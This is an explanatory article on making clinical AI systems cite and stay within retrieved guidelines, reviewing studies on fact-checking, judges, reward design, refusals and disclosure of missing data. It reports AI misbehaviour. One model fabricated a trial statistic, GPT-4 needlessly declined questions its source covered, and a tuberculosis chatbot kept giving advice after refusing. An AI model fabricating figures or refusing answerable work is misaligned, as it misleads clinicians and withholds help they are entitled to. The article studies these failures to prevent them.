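Medical experts reviewed the results on four sets of questions. The researchers had used the first set to develop the system.

| Questions | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were really false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
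|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system caught about half of the false facts on questions that were not used to develop it. The paper's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but that was the best result among seven models, for MedGemma on the first set. Hallucinations made up a few percent of that model's facts, so the 80% is based on a small number of errors.

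The real cases benefited most. Vladika and colleagues explain that guidelines contained nearly direct answers to the other questions, which left less to correct. The larger benefit for real cases is encouraging for clinical use because real patients rarely match a guideline so neatly, but the system still missed more than half of the false facts in these cases.

This method attaches sources to an existing answer. That is defensible because a clinician can check whether a passage supports a statement but can't observe whether the model used it. GPT-4o's first choice of passage for a fact was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its top three 91.9% of the time. A tool that displays only one passage per fact would show the wrong one for a quarter of facts. The application also has to add the newly fetched passages to its record of the retrieval set, or its validator will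 reject their labels.

Splitting an answer into separate facts can remove the conditions that make a statement true. If "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" is separated from the criteria for the lower dose, a checker could find those words in P2 and accept the statement. Checking each fact also misses anything the answer leaves out, such as a warning about bleeding.

The full atomic fact-checking process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. Vladika and colleagues compared it with a simpler method called self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. On a benchmark of adherence to guidelines, self-refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points, while atomic fact-checking raised it by 1.1. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, self-refine raised the score by 0.8 points and atomic fact-checking raised it by 4.4. Atomic fact-checking therefore seems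 most useful for small models that a hospital runs on its own computers, though for larger models it still has the advantage of linking statements to sources, which self-refine does not do.

### A second model as the judge

Developers can also have a separate model compare each statement with the passage it cites. Entailment models are suited to this because they take two texts and estimate the probability that the first implies the second. The application could withhold every statement that scores below a threshold.

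Of 1,000 cited statements like those in the AI Overviews, about 567 would be supported and 433 would not. With HallOumi's error rates, such a filter would pass about 431 of the supported statements and 39 of the unsupported ones. Unsupported statements would fall from 43% of what the reader sees to about 8%, but the filter would also withhold almost a quarter of the supported ones.

Some of these false alarms concern statements that clinicians would accept. Chen and colleagues asked two physicians to judge 300 cited claims and compared their verdicts with GPT-5.5's. The verdicts matched on 91.3% of the claims, and most disagreements involved a claim that required one step of medical inference. The physicians accepted 82% of these inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

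In one example, the source stated that doctors should not use a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. The claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The source does not establish this, though a physician who knows the drug may find it obvious. Some drugs need a lower dose even when the patient's eGFR is above the cutoff for avoiding them, so the automated judge's objection was reasonable.

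Accepting the inference means relying on knowledge from outside the passage. A developer who wants to allow this could have the reply quote the limit of 30 and separately label the conclusion about 72 as an inference. The clinician could then judge the inference without mistaking it for the guideline's recommendation.

Judges that compare an answer with a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, can miss serious medical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues inserted one medical error at a time into answers from OpenAI's o3 and left the rest unchanged. The original and altered answers often received the same score under the rubrics of three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. In one example, the altered answer contained a hundredfold dosing error. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error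 would change the diagnosis or treatment.

A rubric cannot list every wrong dose an answer might contain. In another experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific facts. On the hardest cases, correct and incorrect answers then received the same score 39% of the time, up from 3.6%.

This could also explain the lack of correlation in the AI Overviews study, which scored answers with HealthBench's rubrics. A wrong detail that no criterion mentions would reduce the share of supported statements without affecting the accuracy score. The correlation of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the Overviews ignore their sources. A judge that compares a dose with the cited passage can catch an error that the rubric misses, because the passage contains the correct dose.

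### Rewarding supported citations

A filter only removes unsupported statements after the model has written them. Chen and colleagues instead tried to train the model to write fewer of them. They report a "fabrication rate", the share of claims that have no citation or whose cited passages do not support them. The term is misleading because the cited documents exist.

Rewarding only correct answers worsened this rate from 16.5% to 31.8%, while accuracy improved from 69.6% to 74.6%. The reward was the same whether a correct answer came from the passages or from memory, so training did not encourage the extra work of basing claims on evidence.

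In the paper's example, the model recommended a suitable treatment, including empagliflozin, for a man with diabetes and an earlier heart attack. It wrote that a trial had shown a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was for deaths from cardiovascular causes. The model had not retrieved the trial and gave no citation for the figure. A clinician who believed the 38% figure would have overestimated the benefit almost threefold.

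The revised reward is

*ag* + 0.5*f* + 0.2*v* − 0.1*n*.

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An entailment model gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1, based only on the passages that the claim cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, *f* is the average score and the gate *g* is 1. If any claim scores lower, *f* is −0.5 and *g* is 0, so the answering model gets no credit for a correct answer. The last two terms, which are smaller, reward relevant searches (*v*) and penalise a large number of searches (*n*).

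Suppose a correct answer has three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Without the search terms, its reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.87, or about 1.43. If the third claim scores 0.4 instead, the reward falls to −0.25. A wrong answer with the original three scores would get 0.43, so this training rewards a wrong answer with supported claims more than a correct one with an unsupported claim.

The fabrication rate fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, about the same as with the simpler reward. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the other terms, the fabrication rate was 12.8%. Without the gate, a correct answer with one unsupported claim would still earn a reward of 0.75, which explains why the model would keep writing such answers. The results were similar with a model twice as large.

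GPT-5.5 judged these results, but a different model supplied the support scores during training. This makes it less likely that the agent only learned to exploit weaknesses in the training judge.

Physicians judged 29.9% of the sampled claims from the version rewarded only for correct answers to be fabricated, compared with 5.2% from the version with the revised reward. The researchers took 150 claims from each version and deliberately overrepresented those that GPT-5.5 had judged fabricated. This should have made the rates higher than in the full set, but they are nearly the same. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 150. The review confirms which version was better, but its percentages are not reliable estimates.

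When the researchers doubled the weight of *f*, the reward for support, the summaries covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, but the model hedged more and its accuracy fell by about one point. Hospitals that use a closed model through an API usually cannot train it this way, so they will have to rely on checking its output.

### Sources that support the statement but are unfit to use

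A passage can fully support a statement and still come from a document clinicians should not rely on. Agnoli and colleagues found that commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often among the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews than among Google's top five ordinary results. The cited pages also scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as disclosing funding, although the differences were small.

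Retracted research is a more serious problem. Suppose the corpus contains a report of a drug trial that the journal later retracts because the data were false. The search can still return the report, and its text still supports whatever the model quotes from it. Code can check the corpus against a list of retracted papers, but it has to repeat the check regularly because a retraction can come years after publication.

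When a trial is retracted, the guidelines that relied on it stay the same until the medical society revises them. Developers could flag any recommendation whose references include a retracted paper, and a clinician would then have to decide whether the remaining evidence is strong enough.

The stored copy of a guideline may also differ from the published one. Vladika's and Chatrath's teams both converted PDF documents into text before their systems searched them. If the conversion dropped the decimal point from "2.5 mg", the apixaban passage would recommend 25 mg. A model that copied this would recommend ten times the correct dose, and its sentence would pass the label check, the number check and any test of whether the passage supports it. Someone with access to the database could make the same change on purpose.

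Developers can detect later changes to a passage by storing a hash of it when a clinician or pharmacist approves it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. The application can reject any passage that no longer matches its hash. This does not reveal errors already present at approval, so someone has to compare the doses with the original PDF first.

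Training a model to follow its passages makes such errors more dangerous. The version of MedAgent-R1 with the revised reward lost the most accuracy when its passages were irrelevant, and it would probably also repeat an altered dose more often. A model that relied on memory might have written 2.5 mg despite the faulty passage. Developers could have the model use its memory to flag any dose in a passage that seems wrong, and leave the correction to a person who can check the published guideline.

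## Declining when the retrieved guidelines do not answer the question

Checking whether a passage supports a statement helps only if the search found a passage on the right subject. For the chest pain patient, the search returned only passages on atrial fibrillation, and the system could not explain in its safe reply why it had found nothing better. Knowing the reason would help the clinician decide whether to look elsewhere, reword the question or call a specialist.

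### Three reasons for having no answer

The corpus may lack the guideline, the search may have missed it, or the guideline may not address the question.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the guideline | The hospital never added a guideline on acute coronary syndromes | Consulting the guideline elsewhere, and adding it to the corpus |
| The search missed the passage | The passage on angiography ranked eighth, and the search returned five | Searching again |
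| The guideline is silent | The atrial fibrillation guideline gives the dose of apixaban, but no advice on missed doses | Asking a pharmacist or specialist |

A system that declines to answer can do harm by giving the wrong reason. If the search missed a passage and the system replies that the guideline doesn't cover the question, the clinician may stop looking for a recommendation that exists. If a guideline doesn't mention a treatment, that is also not a recommendation against it, just as a symptom missing from the record may still be present.

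Searches fail often enough to affect the accuracy of answers. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck. Each model received five passages per question. Two experts rated 50 of the 340 answers as wrong, and the researchers traced 40 of these to the search. Some passages contained mix-ups between surgery on the artery and stenting, and others contained tables that had become unreadable. A few of the 40 may have been sensible refusals, since the rating scale counted any reply that did not address the question as wrong.

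### Telling the causes apart

The application can start with a list of the guidelines in the corpus and use code or a model to compare the question with each one's title and scope. This can establish, for example, that none is about acute coronary syndromes. The check fails when the advice is in an unexpected guideline. A recommendation on stopping anticoagulants before an operation might be in a surgical guideline instead of the one on atrial fibrillation.

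A relevance threshold discards passages that match the question poorly. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for searching NICE guidelines and gives an example. For a question about treating a clot in a deep vein, the right passage has a similarity of 0.95 and a passage on hormone replacement therapy has 0.15, so any threshold between those scores would keep the first and discard the second.

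A passage that covers the right subject but doesn't contain the answer is harder to exclude. If a clinician asks what a patient should do after missing a dose of apixaban, the passage on apixaban dosing will score highly because it is about the same drug. A threshold high enough to reject it would probably reject useful passages too.

Some ways of combining searches also make a threshold meaningless. The NICE system ranks passages once by meaning and once by matching words, then gives each passage the score

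Σ *w* ÷ (*k* + *r*),

where *r* is the passage's rank in one search, *w* is that search's weight, *k* is a constant, and the sum covers both searches. If *k* is 60 and both weights are 1, a passage that ranks first in both searches scores 2/61, or about 0.033. It gets this score whether it answers the question or is merely the least irrelevant passage in the corpus. Developers therefore need to apply the threshold to the original similarity, or to the score from a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together.

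Before the system writes an answer, a model checks whether the retrieved passages together contain enough information to answer the question. For the missed dose of apixaban, this sufficiency check should classify the passage as relevant but insufficient.

*Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support*, by Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), describes a system for eye diseases that comes close to this. The system, Oph-Guid-RAG, works as follows:

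1. It splits a complex question into up to three smaller ones and decides whether each needs guidelines.
2. It rewrites those that do in terms closer to the guidelines' own, and searches images of 7,001 guideline pages.
3. GPT-5.2 examines each page the search returns and keeps it only if it is relevant to both the original question and the smaller one.
4. If too little relevant evidence remains, the model answers from parametric knowledge.

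Splitting the question is useful because guidelines may cover only part of it. But the third step checks only whether a guideline is relevant, not whether it answers the question. For example, a page on the dose of an eye drop is relevant to a question about missed doses even if it never mentions them.

A sufficiency check can fail too. A model that knows the answer from training may not notice that the passages don't contain it. Developers can guard against this by using the same quotation check on the passages as on patient notes. The model may also be too strict and reject passages that imply the answer without stating it.

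If the passages are insufficient, a second search can show whether the first one missed something. Repeating the same search would return the same passages, so the application has to fetch more, reword the question or use another method. Lewis and colleagues tested their search on 7,901 questions, each written by a model from a particular passage. With their best reranker, that passage was missing from the top five results for 1.8% of questions, from the top ten for 0.9% and from the top 15 for 0.5%.

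The search would probably miss more often with clinicians' questions than with questions written from a passage, which tend to share the passage's wording. Lewis and colleagues found that vague questions generally led to poor results, which is a good reason to reword the question for the second search.

Changing the search method can also help. In a similar test by Vach and colleagues, the search they had used with the models missed the original passage 25% of the time, while simple word matching missed it 18% of the time. But on the NICE guidelines, word matching left 19% of passages out of the top five results, compared with 4% for the best search by meaning. A developer can't assume either method will work better on a new corpus, so it makes sense to run both.

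When a second search also fails, the guideline may not answer the question, but the failed searches don't prove that. The application could load the whole guideline, as AMIE does, and have a model look for an answer, but the model could still miss one in an unreadable table. The system can therefore report only that it searched a particular guideline and found no passage that answers the question.

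### Curated pages, web pages and no retrieval

If every test question has an answer in the corpus, researchers can measure how often a system declines needlessly but not whether it declines when it should. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured both. They wrote 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer. The website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review, covered only 31 of them.

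They put the questions to six chatbots between May and September 2024. Two searched the Cancer Information Service's website, two used Google results, and two had no retrieval. In each pair, one chatbot used GPT-4 and the other used GPT-3.5. The researchers prompted the chatbots to admit when they did not know the answer. The table gives the number of replies out of 31 that declined to answer or contained a hallucination. The researchers defined hallucinations as invented names, unsupported claims or errors that could cause medical harm.

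| Chatbot | Covered: declined | Covered: hallucination | Not covered: declined | Not covered: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated website, GPT-4 | 9 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Curated website, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| No retrieval, GPT-4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| No retrieval, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

Of all 372 replies, 31% were refusals to answer and 19% contained a hallucination. The chatbots that used the curated website declined every question it did not cover. This was a fairly easy test, because the covered questions came from the website itself and the others came from a public question-and-answer forum. One forum question was about which mushroom is most effective against cancer. A clinician's question about a missed dose would be closer to what the corpus covers, and harder to classify as covered or not.

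GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the curated website covered. Nishisako and colleagues suspect errors in the search or the database. However, GPT-3.5 searched the same website and answered 30 of the 31 questions, with hallucinations in only two answers. The search therefore probably found enough information for most of the questions, and GPT-4 was too strict about using it.

These needless refusals limit what a system can claim when it declines. If the website covered 900 of 1,000 questions and GPT-4's rates stayed the same, GPT-4 would decline the 100 questions that the website does not cover and about 261 that it does. A message that the website has no information on the subject would be false for about 72% of the declined questions.

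Web search helped little with questions the curated website did not cover. GPT-4 with Google hallucinated in 6 of the 16 such questions it answered (38%), compared with 11 of 31 (35%) without retrieval. It gave fewer harmful answers with Google only because it declined more questions. Google did not reduce the number of hallucinations for GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that some of the web pages were unreliable, in which case the models may have repeated errors from those pages.

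### A fixed refusal and a self-controlled test

Lewis and colleagues instructed their NICE system to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if the retrieved passages contained nothing relevant. They tested it with models from 2025, including GPT-4.1. Seven clinicians rated GPT-4.1's answers to 70 questions that the guidelines cover, giving an average accuracy of 98.7%. But the researchers did not test whether the system rejects questions that no guideline covers, which they consider essential for safety.

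The fixed message also goes further than ten passages can support. The researchers downloaded 2,164 NICE documents and kept 300, all clinical guidelines. They left out the technology appraisals, which assess whether new medicines work well enough to justify their cost. A clinician who asked about a new drug and received this message might conclude that NICE had published nothing about it.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to the same 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from it. The models were from 2025, and the comparison took place in July 2026. Each model was compared with itself, so differences between models could not explain the result. With the passages, the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42%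 to 4%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the March 2021 guideline, so it may have marked a model's correct recall of a newer recommendation as a hallucination. In an earlier round, human reviewers had flagged only 1.3% to 11.3% of answers, and the system with access to the guideline did not have the lowest rate. When the reviewers rescored the answers, their ratings agreed closely with the judge's, but this is weak evidence that the judge was unbiased because they could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used retrieval.

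This experiment supports using retrieval for questions the corpus covers. It does not show whether the models would decline to answer other questions, because all 50 test questions came from the guideline.

### The argument for a closed corpus

The closed-corpus rule is the citation limit under another name. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A clinician can check a recommendation only against the text that the system shows.
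2. A guideline recalled from training may be outdated or invented, and the wording gives no sign of this.
3. Naming a guideline makes a recommendation more persuasive, even when the clinician has not checked it.

It follows that a system should not name a guideline it has not retrieved.

The first premise is a little too strong, since the clinician could look up the 2025 guideline on acute coronary syndromes without the system. But they would have to find the right page of a long document during a busy shift, and the system is meant to save them that work.

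Good evidence supports the second premise, including the fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi counted. When Lewis and colleagues told o4-mini to use only NICE guidelines but gave it no passages, it scored 35% on an automated measure of whether the guidelines supported its answers, compared with 99.5% when it had passages. Retrieved guidelines can also be out of date, as the 2021 document on mouth cancer may be, but the application has their edition and date on file and can display them.

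The third premise is about readers, so researchers would have to test it with clinicians. It seems plausible because a clinician who recognises the name of a real guideline has a reason to trust the advice.

The argument supports a limit on citations, but it justifies withholding uncited knowledge only if sharing that knowledge does more harm than withholding it. The Japanese study gives an idea of the trade-off. On the 31 questions that the curated website did not cover, GPT-4 without retrieval gave 20 answers without hallucinations and 11 with them. The curated chatbots avoided those hallucinations by declining to answer any of the 31 questions.

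That is a reasonable trade-off for a public service, because a frightened patient cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. A specialist might prefer to evaluate all 31 answers. Newer models may have a better ratio, but Vollmer and colleagues' judge still found hallucinations in 28% of GPT-5's answers when the model had no access to the guideline.

### Patients whom no guideline covers

Some patients fall outside every guideline, so a system limited to guidelines would decline to answer when the clinician most needs help. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions about such patients, based on case reports, which are doctors' descriptions of unusual patients. Each question asks for the next step when standard options do not apply or have run out. Without any documents, GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 56% of the time, and specialised medical models reached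 at most 42%. When the researchers supplied relevant articles from a collection of 53,617 case reports, GPT-5.2 reached up to 82%.

The 82% is probably too high for real patients, because the collection included the reports that the questions came from. The researchers had changed details such as the patient's age but kept the answers the same, so a search could find the answer itself. A new patient is unlikely to have such a close match. Each expected answer is also only what one team did for one patient, and there may have been a better option.

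Even so, the result supports widening the corpus rather than relying on memory. The closed-corpus rule allows a hospital to add case reports alongside its guidelines, so a clinician can read what happened to the earlier patient. The reply has to make clear that its source is a single case, or the clinician may mistake it for a medical society's recommendation.

### General models that outscore clinical tools

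Benchmark results appear to count against clinical tools that rely on retrieved sources. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on 1,000 test items than the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the latter an assistant from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference.

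A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and both companies criticized it, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, and called on *Nature Medicine* to retract the study.

Even if the scores are right, they do not measure the effect of restricting a tool's sources, because the study compared finished products. These can differ in their underlying model, search, instructions and style of answer, any of which could explain a lower score. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told JMIR that large general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they can take in specialist data. If that is the explanation, a clinical tool could improve by adopting a stronger model while keeping the same restrictions.

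To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give one model the same passages under two sets of instructions, one that allows it to add information from its training and one that forbids this. They would also need questions that the passages do not answer. Vollmer and colleagues used the same model throughout but tested only the addition of passages. Their prompt was identical in both conditions and did not tell the model to rely on the guideline alone.

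The results suggest that a benchmark that measures only accuracy might miss the value of retrieval. With the retrieved passages, GPT-5's accuracy rose by only 0.30 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance, but the share of its answers with hallucinations fell from 28% to 4%.

### Labelling what has no source

Under a middle position, the limit on citations stays, but the model may add general knowledge if the reply labels it as having no retrieved source. The safe reply to the chest pain question included general knowledge, the advice to record an ECG, but did not label it as coming from the model's training.

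An application can help keep sourced and unsourced content apart by asking for them in separate fields, requiring a passage label for every claim in the sourced field, and scanning the unsourced field for guideline names. A model could still put a dose from its training data in the sourced field and label it with a real passage, so that field also needs a check that each labelled passage supports its claim.

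Despite the label, a clinician in a hurry may remember the dose and forget that it had no source. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what the model may add from memory. Oph-Guid-RAG's design suggests which answers to restrict, because it sends questions about drug regimens, numerical thresholds, contraindications and follow-up intervals to the guidelines. An outdated or invented answer to these questions could directly harm a patient, so a cautious system would decline to answer them if the search found nothing. It could still use its memory to explain a medical term or advise seeking urgent help.

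Oph-Guid-RAG is less cautious because it answers from memory when it lacks evidence. It then combines its answers to the smaller questions into one answer and attaches the guideline pages it used. Unless the combined answer identifies the parts that came from memory, a reader could assume the attached pages support all of it.

The system scored higher for accuracy than GPT-5.2 alone on the hard questions in HealthBench (0.658 compared with 0.596). That comparison tests retrieval together with the fallback of answering from memory, so it does not show whether the fallback helped.

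### A refusal that could mislead a patient

A system can also decline correctly and then add something dangerous. *TBAid* (Meka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about tuberculosis for patients and health workers. It has no document retrieval and limits the topic rather than the sources. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is instructed to answer questions on any other topic with a polite refusal "and nothing more".

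When asked for the symptoms of a heart attack, TBAid declined to answer and advised anyone concerned about such symptoms to consult a healthcare provider immediately. It then listed the symptoms of tuberculosis, including chest pain, and advised anyone who had them to consult a provider, but didn't say to do so immediately. Someone with chest pain who feared a heart attack could see the symptom listed under tuberculosis and wait for an appointment.

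The list may be medically accurate and within the chatbot's permitted topic, but it is dangerous as a response to a question about a heart attack. The hospital's system could make the same mistake by declining to discuss acute coronary syndromes and then summarising its five passages on atrial fibrillation.

Meka and colleagues report that their chatbot, TBAid, rejected off-topic questions with 100% accuracy, but in all three examples they give, it continued after declining. When asked how to treat diabetes, it declined and then recommended dietary changes, exercise and regular check-ups. When asked about taking vitamin D every day, it declined and then suggested that vitamin D might help prevent tuberculosis. Tests of a system's refusals therefore need to examine the whole response.

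The published code should have prevented all three replies, because it sends a fixed refusal to any question that contains none of ten keywords, and these questions contain none. The replies clearly came from the model, so the filter cannot have been working as published.

The filter would also make errors. It searches for "ct" anywhere in the text, so it would accept any question containing the word "doctor". It converts each question to lower case but looks for "DOTS" in capitals, so it would reject "What is DOTS?", a question about a standard tuberculosis treatment programme. Another version of the keyword list in the paper includes "chest", which would let a message about crushing chest pain reach a model allowed to discuss only tuberculosis.

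A safer system would check for possible emergencies before it applies the topic limit. If it found one, it would send only a short message approved by clinicians. Developers can store that message in the corpus so that the system can retrieve and cite it like any other document. The closed-corpus rule would still hold, and a person with chest pain would receive clear advice to call an ambulance.

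## Telling the clinician what is missing

An emergency doctor treating the patient with chest pain needs to know that the system answered without an ECG. A specific disclosure appears only when something is missing and identifies what it is. Many applications instead print the same warning under every reply, such as "AI-generated content may be incomplete. Check all information before use." This is true, but the warning would also appear if the application had received the ECG, so the doctor can't use it to tell whether the ECG was missing.

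### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose the application can search the hospital's ECG archive, and finds a recording made earlier that afternoon. It could put this above its reply:

> This answer does not use an ECG. The archive lists one from 14:10 today, but the application did not load it. I recommend opening it now, because ST elevation would call for urgent treatment. The note does not mention anticoagulants, diabetes or smoking. I counted high blood pressure as the only risk factor in the 3 HEART points so far, and diabetes and smoking together would add a point. I also recommend asking about anticoagulants before starting one.

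The first paragraph names the missing item and explains that the hospital has it. The second states what the answer assumes and what would change the answer. Given only the general warning, the doctor would have to work this out by comparing the reply with the record.

What the doctor should do next depends on whether an ECG was never done or was done but never reached the application. The application can often narrow down which of these happened.

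| What the application finds | What it can report | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A recording that it did not load | "An ECG from 14:10 is on file. This answer does not use it." | Open the ECG |
| An order but no recording | "Someone ordered an ECG at 14:05. The archive has no recording." | Check the machine, and record one if necessary |
| No order and no recording | "The application found no ECG order or recording for this visit." | Ask whether anyone has recorded one, and otherwise record it now |
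| No response from the archive | "The application could not search the ECG archive." | Look in the archive directly |

None of these messages means that nobody recorded an ECG, because the tracing could still be on the machine or on paper. Only an entry by a person, such as "ECG not done, patient refused", would support that conclusion.

Code should write these messages, since it has the file list and the archive search result. A language model asked to summarise them might turn "not loaded" into "not done". The disclosure also has to stay with the answer when software copies the answer into the record, or it could disappear, as the acknowledgments did in Vohra's melanoma answers.

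A typical note omits dozens of findings, and a doctor would probably ignore a list of forty missing items as readily as a general warning. The application can first show the items that could change the decision, using the same test it uses to choose its questions, and put the rest behind a link.

### Where the system looked

An AI's report that a patient's record contains no ECG is only as reliable as its search of that record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* describes Scout, a platform that Duke University's health system built to answer questions about one patient's record at a time. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks involving 37,002 patient records. In July 2026, Duke made it available to 8,306 clinician accounts across its hospitals, provided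 each clinician first completed a short course.

Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and selecting the citation opens the source note or result. In an earlier trial, reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no fabricated content, although the true fabrication rate could be as high as 1.6%. But a clinician cannot check a missing item this way, because it has no source to open.

Scout's results depend on settings the user chooses. They can limit the search to a range of dates, and decide whether to include records from other organisations and data outside the clinical notes. If a clinician searches only this hospital's records from the past 30 days, an older ECG will not appear. "No ECG found" would then be misleading unless the message added "in this hospital's records for the past 30 days".

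Hospitals can save money by narrowing the search. The median task cost $0.13 with a 30-day window and $1.51 with the patient's whole history. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the "all time" option and replaced it with a two-year window, though users can still enter earlier dates. This seems a sensible saving, but it makes it more important for the reply to state which dates were searched.

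A search can also fail partway through. In May 2026, Duke's developers found a rare fault in which Scout's evidence retrieval could stop after it had started returning results. Scout could then have written its final answer without any evidence, because the check for evidence ran too early. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release. A disclosure needs separate wording for such failures, because "nothing found" would imply that the record lacked the information when the search had actually failed.

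### What clinicians' prompts ask for

In 15.6% of the tasks, the prompt restricted Scout to the record or to supplied evidence, or prohibited unsupported inference. In 15.1%, it specified how to represent missing information. A prompt could do both, so these percentages cannot be added.

The paper's examples show that some instructions make gaps harder to recognise. The table describes what a reader would see if the finding was missing from the record and the model followed the instruction.

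| Instruction | Result | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Return "Unknown" if unavailable | "Unknown" | The search did not find the item |
| Put "N/A" if the field cannot be found | "N/A" | The item is unavailable, or does not apply to this patient |
| Leave the examination field blank if not noted | A blank | Nobody recorded the finding, or the model skipped the field |
| Answer yes or no on loss of consciousness | "Yes" or "No" | Nothing reliable, because neither answer is correct |
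| Omit cancer and organ transplants if the patient has had neither | No mention | The patient has had neither, or the record does not cover them |

The last two do not address missing data, so they do not distinguish unknown from absent. "Not documented" would be a clearer entry in each of the last four rows.

Restricting a model to certain sources can create gaps. One of the prompts that the researchers counted as restrictions limited Scout to notes by doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The summary would then omit an allergy recorded only in a nurse's note.

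The percentages describe only the requests, because GPT-5.6 Luna labelled each distinct prompt from its text alone, without the patient's record or Scout's response. The labels therefore cannot show whether data were missing, whether Scout followed the instruction or whether its reply disclosed a gap. A physician reviewed a sample, but the researchers did not estimate the labels' accuracy.

The percentages also don't measure how many clinicians thought about missing data, because the researchers counted a prompt each time someone used it. In 45.6% of tasks, clinicians used either a saved prompt or one repeated across patients. A single author, whether a careful one or one who wrote "leave blank", could account for hundreds of tasks. Only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed Duke's approval process for use across the health system.

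A prompt with no instruction on missing data is also ambiguous. A clinician who asks "is patient on immunotherapy?" presumably wants to be told when the answer isn't in the record, and may expect Scout to do this without being asked. About 85% of tasks contained no instruction on missing data, so developers need to make reporting it the default.

Duke took this approach to a different problem. Clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The developers told it to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. They added this rule first to the prompt under test, then to the saved version, and finally to the instructions that apply to all Scout users.

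### The US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses missing inputs in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
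3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the software's purpose, its required inputs, and how its developers built and validated it. The output itself should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient and identify anything unknown, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

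In the chest pain case, a missing input would be an ECG that never arrived, and a corrupted input would be an ECG file made unreadable by an interrupted upload. An unexpected input might be a weight of 7 kg for an adult. The output should report these problems for the individual patient, because a general disclaimer in a manual would not.

In one example from FDA's guidance, software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up, and reports how many days of data are missing. The number of missing days is more informative than an "incomplete" label because an average based on 28 days is more reliable than one based on three.

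The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the September 2022 version. The 2022 text, in a copy published by the consultancy Innolitics, has the same sentence on missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The 2026 version adds that software should avoid information overload by prioritizing what matters most for the decision. This supports a short disclosure, with more detail available on request.

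In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion. It still does under the fourth, because a professional who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

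The chest pain system would therefore probably count as a device. FDA gives a very similar example of software that combines ST changes from ECG reports with blood tests for heart damage to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The agency classifies that software as a device even though it reads the ECG reports rather than the tracings.

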